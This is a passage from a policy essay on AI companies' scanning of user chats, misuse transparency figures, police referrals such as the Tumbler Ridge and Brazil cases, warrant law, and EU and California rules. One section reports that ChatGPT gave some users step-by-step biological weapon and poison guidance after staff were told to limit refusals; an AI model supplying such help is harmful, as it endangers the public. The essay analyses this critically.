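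The law would need to define each line carefully, and "confirmed" would be the hardest to define. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects new images of child abuse, and the companies that tried it early reported their results in different ways. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags, while invideo AI said that one flagged case in four led to a ban, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). These figures measure different things, because a reviewer may agree that a flag was right and still decide against a ban, and a company gets a higher percentage if it counts only the flags its software was surest about.

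Companies should be able to produce the number easily once the law defines it. Google's *What is CSAM?* says that specialist staff confirm the new abuse images its classifiers find, so Google could count the flags that staff reject.

Police may need months to decide whether a threat was real, so companies would have to update their figures on the outcomes of referrals in later reports, as prosecutors do when old wiretaps lead to convictions. The police could also report the referrals they receive. The gap between the telephone companies' figures and the official wiretap totals came to light only because two groups kept separate counts. Child abuse reports already have a second record because the National Center receives every one.

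### Would the figures do harm?

A fraudster would learn little from seeing that a company flagged 400,000 conversations for fraud, because the total doesn't show which words trigger a flag or what score a message needs. Companies could still object that criminals would study the numbers, and that risk is greater with rare harms. If a company reported three flags for biological weapons in six months, someone who had asked about pathogens and kept his account might guess that he had gone unnoticed.

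Companies could copy how governments handle small, sensitive numbers. American law lets companies publish the number of national security requests they receive only in broad ranges, so OpenAI gives its total for late 2025 as between 0 and 249. Anthropic also delays its figure by a year. A regulator could receive the exact count for biological weapons while the public saw a range.

OpenAI has already published information more useful to an abuser than any of these totals, in the model card it released with the image classifier. A model card describes how a model performs and where it fails, and this one (OpenAI, 2026) includes a section on known limitations and results for different groups of children. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the main detection signal caught about 61 percent of the abuse images tagged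 as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported.

They argue that hiding such a weakness does not remove it, and that developers need to know about it to fix it. Other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't check whether their tools protect Black children any better. If OpenAI could publish this about the worst images its users upload, it is hard to see why the number of fraud flags must stay secret.

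Published figures can mislead, because a company that searches more thoroughly will report more abuse and may look like the more dangerous service. Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism, and even of legal liability, has discouraged companies from being open about performance. A voluntary system makes this worse, because the first company to admit to many false alarms gets bad publicity while competitors that publish nothing look careful. If the law required every large provider to publish on the same day, no company would be singled out for going first.

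A company could also increase the share of its flags that reviewers confirm without improving its monitoring. If it raised the score that triggers a flag, reviewers would see only the obvious cases and more misuse would escape. Companies should therefore also report how much known misuse their software detects in tests. OpenAI published both kinds of figures for its new image classifier. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right. Both figures are needed because a worse tool could have achieved either one alone.

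The last objection is that companies with different products and customers can't be compared. OpenAI warns in its cover letter that its European data may not be directly comparable across services or from one period to the next. Part of the problem is that companies choose what to count, which common definitions like those in the European templates are meant to fix. But even with common definitions, a chatbot for teenagers and a coding tool for banks would still attract different kinds of misuse.

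Regulators can still learn from an imperfect comparison. According to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, the European Commission found that online platforms had reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, a total that covers platforms with very little in common. If the companies behind two similar chatbots reported that reviewers confirmed half of one company's flags for violence and a twentieth of the other's, a regulator would have good reason to ask both how they set their flagging software.

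The most dependable comparison is between a company's current figures and its earlier ones. It works only if the company keeps counting the same way, which Anthropic did not do when it switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. A company that needed to change a definition could publish figures under both the old and new definitions for one period.

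## When can a conversation reach the police?

Conversations reach the police when the company volunteers them or the state compels the company to hand them over. A judge usually has to approve a demand for the contents of a chat, but a company can volunteer them without anyone's approval.

### What a company may volunteer

If the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers AI chats, as Pfefferkorn argues, a provider may give their contents to the government only under one of the Act's exceptions. The exception written for threats, section 2702(b)(8), lets a provider disclose communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury to anyone requires disclosure without delay.

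This leaves the decision almost entirely to the company. It may withhold data even when the police ask for it, and in the second half of 2025 OpenAI gave data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. If the company does disclose data, it has to prove only that it honestly believed the danger was real.

Other exceptions might apply. A provider may disclose messages with the consent of the sender or the recipient, and an AI company could argue that its terms supply the sender's consent or that it is itself the recipient. A provider may also tell the police about a crime if it came across the messages "inadvertently", but that exception would be hard to apply to a company that was scanning for such messages.

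Section 2702(d) requires the Attorney General to tell Congress's judiciary committees each year how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about, and to summarize the reasons for the disclosures in cases that closed without charges. This information would help show how often companies raise false alarms, but it covers only disclosures to the Justice Department, not reports made directly to local police, such as Anthropic's in the Florida case.

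Providers must report child abuse material they know about, though they need not search for it. The emergency exception allows them to report a threat but doesn't require it. The difference makes some sense, because an abuse image is illegal regardless of the user's plans, while a threat matters mainly because of what the user may do next.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's software detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. According to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* (2026), the victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and an education assistant. Bloomberg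 Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured.

Two days after Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting, the company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to the minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. It had since consulted mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts and made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI could now refer an account even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, as long as there might be a risk of imminent violence. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria.

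O'Leary dated the work with the experts to several months before her letter, so OpenAI may well have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If it did, it apparently never reviewed the accounts it had closed under the old criteria. Searching old chats again intrudes on privacy, but OpenAI could have limited this search to accounts that reviewers had already read and banned for violence.

The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. OpenAI gave that account to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the community, according to 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman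 Apologizes to British Columbia Community*.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police had earlier taken firearms from her because of concerns about her mental health, and she had been hospitalized under the province's mental health law. The police might have acted quickly on a report about her chats, or decided they had already done what they could. One of the weapons she used was an untraced firearm.

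Still, the case gives a good reason for a lower threshold. OpenAI could see the chats and the police knew the history of guns and hospital stays, but neither had both. A company that waits for proof of imminent planning before contacting the police must judge the danger alone, without the facts that would help it most.

### More than 200 referrals

Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* cites a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals, a pace of over 800 a year and more than 25 times the earlier rate. It may have more users now or count referrals differently, but neither seems likely to explain an increase that large.

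OpenAI now also makes voluntary referrals more often than governments request the content of chats. It received about 24 such requests a month in the first half of 2026 and made at least 67 referrals a month in the following quarter.

OpenAI has not said how many of its referrals concerned a real danger. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and did not define the warning signs it looks for. Rijo reports that OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news stories as evidence, one about an arrest in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

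The Florida story may be about the man described in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In March the 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and he recorded details about places she often went. After OpenAI reported him, he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. This looks like a good referral, but he had named a victim and a deadline, so he would probably have met the old criteria too. His case therefore doesn't show that the looser criteria work better.

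### The arrest in Brazil

For almost two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about killing. He said in one message that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but the man refused because one of them was a child. In another, he said he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from. The messages and the police account appear in InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's reporting.

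OpenAI alerted the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. The state police believed the farmer planned to kill his eight-year-old son by June 20, so they arrested him on June 19, three days after the case reached them. At his home they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. The head of the state's cybercrime police said that everything the company had reported proved true.

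That goes further than the evidence. The noose suggests that the man was in danger himself, but in September the police still did not know what the bottles contained. He spent 54 days in custody and left on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son and the boy's mother. Prosecutors had not charged him by September. OpenAI cited the arrest to support its figure of 200 referrals, but the arrest can't be one of them because it came before the third quarter began.

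The man denies that he meant to harm the boy, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. This objection is serious because a question about where a desire to kill comes from could be a request for help or a boast, and a reader would want to know what ChatGPT had just asked him and whether it treated the exchange as a story. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that specialists question how much such messages can prove without the full conversation.

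American law may explain why the report went through the FBI. The emergency exception covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the SCA defines as an American federal, state or local body. A company that sent chats directly to a foreign police force, as OpenAI seems to have promised Canada it would, would probably need another legal basis, such as the user's consent to its terms.

### Users who asked about biological weapons

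The loosened criteria still miss some of the people who most worry experts. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer how to make biological weapons and poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts, apparently without telling the police. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) asks whether the company should have told them.

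A referral depends on an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Someone who asks how to make ricin may have no victim or date in mind. The emergency exception also fits poorly, because it requires an emergency that can't wait. Companies therefore have a weak basis for telling anyone what they find when they scan for biological weapons, even though the danger of those weapons is their best reason to scan.

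Reporting all of these users would be crude, since some of the hundreds were probably students, novelists or researchers testing the model's safeguards. But banning a user who already has a workable guide only stops him from asking for more. OpenAI could at least look closely at those who got useful answers and refer to the police the ones whose other messages suggest that they meant to use them. It may have done so, but the published accounts don't describe how it chose whom to refer.

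### When the police bring a warrant

Police who already have a suspect can ask a judge for that person's chats. OpenAI's policy is to hand over user content only for a valid warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants, although the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for chat logs, as it does for letters and email, and thinks Anthropic should state its own policy more precisely.

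In the xAI case the FBI knew whose account it wanted. With the 2025 warrant to OpenAI, a Homeland Security agent in Portland, Maine, had a particular prompt and the reply to it but did not know who the user was, so OpenAI had to find the account. The warrant concerned one user and was arguably no more intrusive than asking a telephone company who owns a number.

Pfefferkorn is more concerned that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered the same prompt. Police already make such "reverse" demands, in which they start with a fact and ask a company to find the people who match it. A keyword warrant identifies everyone who typed a phrase into a search engine, and a geofence warrant identifies everyone whose phone was near a certain place at a certain time. After Google started complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter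 of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

A reverse search for prompts could be far more revealing. EFF gives examples of sensitive prompts, such as how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. A list of everyone who had asked either question would expose people whom nobody suspected of anything. OpenAI requires legal demands to identify the accounts they concern "unambiguously", which should rule out demands for such lists, but this is the company's own policy and the company can change it.

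### What *Chatrie* decided

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* on a geofence warrant that police had used to identify a bank robber from location data held by Google. The government's position in such cases draws on an old doctrine that people give up their privacy in information they share with a company. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search, even though Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history. Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

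*Carpenter* protected days or months of location records, and *Chatrie* extends that protection to a few hours, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. It would be odd for the Constitution to protect a few hours of a phone's location but not its owner's conversations with a chatbot. However, *Chatrie* concerned location, and many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly in cases about other kinds of surveillance. Before the Court ruled in *Chatrie*, Pfefferkorn expected lawyers to draw similarly fine distinctions about that ruling.

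The Court also left open whether the warrant was valid. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) notes that the lower courts must decide whether it met the probable cause and particularity requirements. For chats, this is the harder issue. Police could hardly show probable cause to search millions of accounts, but they could argue that only the accounts that match the prompt matter because the computer ignores the rest. The companies use much the same argument to defend their own scanning.

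EFF wants companies to commit to three things without waiting for the courts. They would fight bulk orders, warn users before complying with a legal demand so that users can object, and publish how many demands they receive, with bulk orders counted separately. Advance warning would sometimes help a real suspect destroy evidence or flee, so the promise to warn users would need an exception for cases in which a judge orders secrecy. Fighting bulk orders would do the most good, because a user who never learns of a reverse search can't challenge it.

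*Chatrie* does not limit referrals that a company makes on its own initiative, because the company is not acting for the government.

### A wiretap order for chat logs

A bill in Congress, the People-First Chatbot Act (H.R. 9619), would apply Title III directly to compelled access. Its sponsor, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, introduced it with Greg Casar of Texas on July 9, 2026, according to her office's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026). The House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day, which is the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* (2026).

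The U.S. Congress' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would bar any government entity from compelling access to chat logs without a warrant under section 2518, the part of Title III that sets out the procedure for wiretaps. Police would presumably have to show necessity as well as the probable cause required for an ordinary warrant. They would presumably also have to minimize what they read.

Whether chats deserve more protection than other private writing is debatable. Officers with an ordinary warrant can take a paper diary from a bedroom, but a chat log is usually longer and more varied, and the user often doesn't realize how much of it the company has kept. On the other hand, Congress made wiretaps hard to get because they capture future conversations, including those of people who happen to call. A log of past chats with a machine involves no such callers, even if it mentions other people.

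The procedure would also have to change. A thirty-day limit restricts how long officers can listen, but they could receive a year of old chats all at once. Congress could apply the limit to the period the chats cover, so that investigators would have to justify each month beyond the first. The bill might also cause a problem for state police. Under Title III, state prosecutors can apply for wiretaps only if their state has passed a wiretap law, and a few states have not. Read literally, the bill might leave police in those states with no way to demand a murder suspect's chats.

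The bill would restrict only what governments can compel companies to hand over. The company could still volunteer the same log under the emergency exception, without a judge's approval. If a warrant became much harder to obtain, detectives would have more reason to encourage companies to make referrals. The bill would also probably do little to limit disclosure in private lawsuits. Christakis reports that in December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case.

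Another clause might unintentionally affect referrals. It would prohibit a company from using profiling-based classifications of a user's "personality or behavioral characteristic" except as necessary to fulfill the user's request. A label marking someone as fixated on violence could be such a classification, and the exception probably wouldn't apply because users don't ask for these labels. Courts might read the clause more narrowly, but the sponsors should say whether they mean to stop companies from acting on such labels.

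### Missed threats and false reports

Companies can err by not reporting a dangerous user to the police or by reporting a harmless one. Tumbler Ridge has made the first mistake much more visible than the second, because the account that OpenAI did not refer became widely known, while people whom the police visit over a dark joke or a draft of a thriller rarely make the news.

As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI made 800 referrals a year and one in ten concerned someone who would otherwise have attacked, the referrals would help prevent 80 attacks and send the police after 720 people who were no danger. If the rate were one in a hundred, they would help prevent eight attacks and send the police after 792 people who were no danger. Many people would accept even the second outcome if a mistaken report led to a short conversation with a trained officer. They might not if it led to weeks in jail,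 or to armed police at the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

The right threshold for referring a conversation to the police depends partly on what the police do with the report. The company can't control that, and OpenAI doesn't publish it. The threshold also depends on how users react. The Florida woman said she used Claude like a diary, and the Brazilian farmer asked ChatGPT about his urge to kill. If people like them expect to be referred, some will stop writing, and the chatbot will lose the chance to calm them down or direct them to help, as will the company to notice them.

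A company can sometimes tell someone other than the police. According to Constantin, OpenAI has since July alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In April, OpenAI also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact for when they need support. Both measures are gentler than a police referral and suit a user who is mainly a danger to himself. They are riskier when the person alerted is also the one in danger, as a parent or partner may be.

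When a case worries reviewers but does not meet the emergency test, a company could give a specialist police unit only the user's name and a one-line reason, and withhold the chats until the unit obtained a warrant. The unit could check for weapons and earlier incidents, information that OpenAI lacked in June 2025. The law would have to allow this, because the SCA also restricts what providers may tell the government about a customer's identity. The police would also have a file on people flagged by software, so the unit should have to delete a name when its checks found nothing.

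Lawmakers in Canada or the United States could instead make referrals compulsory, as Congress did for child abuse material. A company that faced a penalty for every missed threat, but none for a mistaken report, would refer almost anyone who wrote angrily. Compulsory reporting strains the police even where the material is plainly illegal. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for standards that would make reports of child abuse more useful and reduce the burden on investigators. A duty to report threats a company has already recognized, without a duty to search for them, would be less likely to make the company an agent of the state, but it might tempt some companies to look less carefully.

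### What Title III's rules on disclosure would add

Title III restricts what officers may do with a conversation after they hear it. Under section 2517, they may share it with other officers only as far as their duties require. If they overhear a crime that the order did not cover, they need a judge's approval before testifying about what they heard. The SCA places no similar limits on chats that a company volunteers. Officers who receive a log because of a threat to a school may also find drug use or an immigration problem in it, and the emergency exception does not stop them from pursuing either.

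A similar rule for referrals would let the police use a chat that a company volunteers to deal with the danger that prompted the referral, and require a judge's permission for any other use. Users could be a little more confident that asking for help would not lead the police to investigate the rest of their lives. The rule would sometimes protect people who had committed crimes, as the wiretap rule does.

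The statute also has an answer to the Brazilian lawyer's complaint. Section 2518(8) requires officers to record intercepted conversations, if possible, in a way that protects the recording from editing, and to give the recordings to the judge to seal as soon as the order expires. The law could likewise require an AI company that makes a referral to preserve the whole conversation, including the model's replies, so that the defense could later obtain it. The police might need only a few messages at first, and a sealed copy would keep the rest available to the defendant, who needs the context.

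A rule modeled on Title III's emergency clause could require a judge's review. Police who received chats in an emergency would have 48 hours to show a judge why they should keep the chats, the same time allowed to officers who start a wiretap without an order. The workload would be manageable, since 800 referrals a year would be fewer than half the number of wiretaps that judges approved in 2025, and some would go to other countries. Judges seldom refuse wiretaps and would probably seldom refuse these requests, but the police would have to write down what the company had told them and what they had found, and the user could eventually learn of the referral.

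These limits would weaken once a chat left the country. Since 2002, Congress has allowed officers to share wiretapped conversations with foreign police when their duties call for it, and an American judge has no authority over what those police do next. In a case like the Brazilian one, a rule could require the FBI to pass on the model's replies along with the user's messages, but it could not control how long the man stayed in jail.

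## Has any law imposed these duties on a company's own scanning?

The European Union has imposed duties much like Title III's on companies that scan private messages, though only when they scan for child sexual abuse. In December 2020 the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on confidential communications, began to cover webmail, messaging apps and internet calls. Some of these services were already scanning messages for child sexual abuse material, and the directive had no provision that allowed it. *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2021) created a temporary exception for companies that met a list of conditions.

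### The conditions

The first condition resembles the necessity requirement. The scanning had to be proportionate and "strictly necessary" for the sole purpose of detecting, removing and reporting abuse material, or detecting and reporting grooming (an adult's attempt to solicit a child). Before using a technology, the company had to assess its effect on users' privacy and consult a data protection authority. That is the closest the regulation came to a wiretap application, in which a judge examines the case against a suspect. The authority examined the technology instead, and the company did not need to suspect anyone.

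The other conditions are more detailed than anything Title III requires of the police:

- **Least intrusive technology.** The tools had to be the least privacy-intrusive in the industry. Software that scanned text could look for patterns pointing to abuse but could not be able to "deduce the substance" of a conversation.
- **Errors.** The company had to keep false alarms as low as possible and correct their consequences without delay.
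- **Human oversight.** A person had to confirm newly found images and suspected grooming before the company reported them. It could report a match with a known image without that check.
- **Retention.** The company could keep what it flagged for at most 12 months, and only for listed purposes such as reporting a crime or handling an appeal.
- **Notice.** It had to tell users clearly that it was scanning, and tell anyone whose account it blocked how to complain.
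- **Yearly reports.** By the end of each January it had to publish the type and volume of data it processed, the cases it found, users' complaints and the error rates of its technologies.

Lawmakers also acknowledged in the preamble that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, contrary to Posner's view that a computer's sifting intrudes on nobody.

The condition on text would be the hardest for an AI company to meet, since detecting a threat depends on what the text means. Even messaging services may have trouble meeting it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) describes grooming detectors as unable to deduce the substance of a conversation, but one of the available tools it lists can interpret full sentences with "linguistic subtleties".

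### Five companies and five ways of counting

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has reviewed the regulation twice. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X submitted figures for 2021 and 2022. X counted suspended accounts, 2.3 million in 2022, but didn't make clear whether they were in Europe or worldwide. Google counted accounts one year and pieces of content the next. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) attributed some of these problems to the lack of a reporting template.

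The Commission adopted a standard form in November 2024. The companies didn't use it for their 2024 reports, arguing that it had arrived too late in the year. X was no longer among the reporting companies, and the social app Yubo had joined them. The table shows what the five reported for 2024.

| Company | Abuse found in the EU | Error rate | How the company worked out the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
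| Google | 1,824 items | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected, as a share of all matches |
| LinkedIn | 1 item | 0% | Reversed account penalties, as a share of appeals |
| Meta | 1.5 million items | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
| Microsoft | More than 5,800 items | None given | Said it had too little data |
| Yubo | 4,484 cases | 13% | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action |

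Among the rates based on a real number of cases, Meta's looks the best, but it includes only mistakes that users successfully appealed. Users appealed about 76,900 items, and Meta restored about 1,800 of them, or 2.3 percent, which is almost twenty times the published rate. Neither rate measures how often the software was wrong. The regulation required companies to report error ratios but didn't define them, and the Digital Services Act has the same weakness.

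Google and Yubo came closer to measuring true error rates, because they compared the software's flags with human reviewers' decisions. Yubo's error rate was about 24 times higher than Google's, though it may include some correct flags on which moderators took no action. Google's figure covers copies of known images, while Yubo was trying to recognize new abuse, including in conversations. Scanning chats for threats or weapons planning is more like Yubo's task, so AI companies may see error rates closer to Yubo's.

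Only LinkedIn reported how much it scanned in Europe. In 2024 it processed more than 24 million images and videos from the EU and found one abusive image. A wiretap that found so little would reflect badly on a prosecutor, although people may avoid sending such images on a service they know scans for them. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide but gave no separate figure for Europe, and the other three gave no volumes.

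Governments were also supposed to publish figures, and many did so poorly. Poland listed 117 reports of online abuse in 2023, while the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children counted 108,800 that concerned Poland. Poland may have been counting something narrower. The European Commission saw such gaps as a sign that the national data were incomplete.

### Could the Commission judge proportionality?

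The regulation required the Commission to consider whether the exception was proportionate. In both 2023 and 2025, it concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer but that there were "no indications" that the exception was disproportionate.

That second statement is weak because the data are too poor to show whether scanning is justified. Under Title III, an officer who wants to listen has to supply the reasons, but the Commission in effect gave the companies the benefit of the doubt.

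Its case for scanning still deserves weight. It pointed to the thousands of children the authorities had identified and the millions of images taken out of circulation, and it refused to set a minimum number of rescued children that would justify scanning. But it could not say how many of the identified children scanning had helped find. Germany reported 19,344 children identified in 2024, and its statistics may include cases unrelated to the internet.

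The companies also sent no information on whether they used the least intrusive technology, or whether they had assessed the effect on privacy and consulted an authority beforehand. This is partly because lawmakers told the Commission to consider whether companies had met these conditions but did not require companies to report on them. A company could therefore complete its report with no evidence of necessity and very little of minimization. National data protection authorities supervise the companies and may hold some of the missing assessments, but neither of the Commission's reviews drew on them.

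An AI company's yearly report should therefore briefly describe the alternatives the company tried and the intrusions it avoided, as well as giving its counts. Otherwise, reporting statistics may be the only one of the three duties that anyone can check.

### The gap of 2026

The exception was due to expire in August 2024, but lawmakers extended it to April 3, 2026. On December 19, 2025, the Commission proposed extending it by two more years, about three weeks after admitting that it could not determine whether the scanning was proportionate.

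The European Parliament wanted a narrower rule. One amendment (European Parliament, 2026) would have limited scanning to users or groups identified by a judicial authority and reasonably suspected of a direct or indirect link to abuse material. This would have brought the regulation close to a wiretap order.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could not agree. On March 26 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exception expired on April 3.

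In a joint statement, published by Microsoft as *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap complained that the expiry had made their legal position unclear, but said they would "continue to take voluntary action". A Commission spokesperson told Politico that companies could no longer proactively look for abuse in private messages without a legal basis, according to The Record's *Big tech vows to continue CSAM scanning in Europe*.

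The lapse weakens the case for rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them on fresh evidence. The deadline did force a real debate, which few statutes get once they are in force. But the evidence had barely improved, and the conditions on scanning expired along with the permission. If the four companies kept their promise, they scanned for almost four months without the exception's 12-month limit on storage or its duty to publish error rates, although the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applied. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the permission expire but keeping the duties in force for any company that continues to scan.

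In July Parliament dropped its demand for court authority, accepting that it could not easily be imposed on this kind of scanning, and sought only to exclude encrypted messages, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. The Council adopted a replacement regulation on July 23, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives July 31 as the date it took effect. It lasts until April 3, 2028. Talks on a permanent law continue, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

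The conditions are nearly the same as before. The main change is that the exception no longer covers end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The text adopted by the Council of the EU also gave the Commission three months to produce a new standard reporting form. Companies must file their first reports within six months, by about the end of January 2027, so this time the form should be ready before they need it.

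But the list of what they must report has not changed. The Commission may divide the list's headings into subheadings, which could clear up the confusion over error rates. The list still has no heading for the least intrusive technology, so the next review will probably have the same gap.

### Why chatbots fall outside

The exception applies to "interpersonal communications services", a term that the regulation borrows from the EU's electronic communications code. The code describes these as services that let a limited number of people exchange information with each other, and the regulation gives messaging, webmail and internet calls as examples. Someone who types to ChatGPT is exchanging information with a company's software, so the term probably doesn't cover the conversation. No court has tested this reading, and a chat that several friends share with an AI model would be harder to classify.

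If chatbots fall outside the term, AI companies never needed the exception. Their scanning for abuse images would have been as lawful in May 2026 as it was in March. They are in roughly the same position as messaging services before December 2020, when only the GDPR governed voluntary scanning. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data and to use no more than it needs, but it doesn't require yearly figures on what the company scanned or how often its scans were wrong.

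If a European tells a friend about an abusive childhood by webmail and software wrongly flags the message, the 12-month limit protects her. If she tells Claude instead, Anthropic may keep the flagged chat for twice as long and its score for even longer. The webmail company only carries her message to someone else, while Anthropic's system is the one she chose to address. That is a reason to treat the two differently, but it has little to do with how long a company should keep a mistaken flag.

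Lawmakers could extend the conditions to chatbots with some changes. The limits on storage, the human check before a report and the notice to users would carry over easily. Lawmakers would have to drop the ban on deducing the substance of text, because it would rule out nearly all scanning for violence or weapons. A limit on what the software may record about a conversation would be a workable substitute.

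### Laws that require companies to look

American states have begun to regulate chatbots directly, but for a different purpose. California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in October 2025, covers "companion" chatbots, which are capable of meeting a user's social needs, and excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for stopping them from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

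From July 2027 these companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not identify users. Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 also requires yearly reports on crisis referrals.

A "referral" here is a message shown to the user, such as a helpline number, and nobody tells the police, so the count of referrals is much less useful for judging how a company monitors misuse. It is closest to the number of flags for a single category in a misuse report. It doesn't show how many conversations the software checked, how often it mistook a song lyric for a plea for help, whether an employee read the chat or how long the company kept it.

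These omissions are defensible when the aim is to prevent suicide. Someone who gets a helpline number she didn't need loses a few seconds, but an innocent person whose chat goes to the police may lose far more. A state that cares mainly about whether companies respond at all can reasonably start with a simple count.

The California law also encourages companies to scan more. A company can't refer suicidal users to a crisis service unless its software looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in everyone's conversations, which are often about health and relationships. Users harmed by a company's violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so companies have a strong reason to avoid missing anyone, and nothing in the reporting duty penalizes false alarms. The threat of lawsuits may also encourage companies to keep records of sensitive chats to prove that they responded.

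The European regulation limits the scanning that companies choose to do but doesn't require any, while California requires detection and sets few limits on what happens to the results. A company could comply with California's law without much intrusion by having the model show the helpline number and add one to a counter, without labeling the account or storing a second copy of the chat. Another company could keep a list of everyone who had mentioned suicide and file the same yearly report. The two reports would differ if the state also required companies to report how many crisis flags were still linked to a user's account.

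## Who would enforce the rules?

The companies that reported to the European Commission sent no evidence that they had used the least intrusive tools, and the Commission did little more than note that it was missing. Title III relies on a judge to ask for that kind of evidence and on the people whom investigators overhear to challenge mistakes, but both checks are weaker in practice than in the statute.

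### Judges, seals and notices

Under Section 2518 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the judge who approves a wiretap may require investigators to report on their progress and on why they need to keep listening. When the order expires, the judge seals the recordings, which must be kept for at least ten years and can be destroyed after that only with a judge's permission.

Prosecutors can't use a recording without the seal unless they have a satisfactory explanation for its absence. A lawyer told the Supreme Court in 1990 that a trial judge in Connecticut had excluded two groups of tapes because agents had not sealed them quickly enough. But in *United States of America v. Terrance Tobias Tennille* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the defendant complained of similar delays, and a magistrate judge recommended denying his motion to exclude the recordings.

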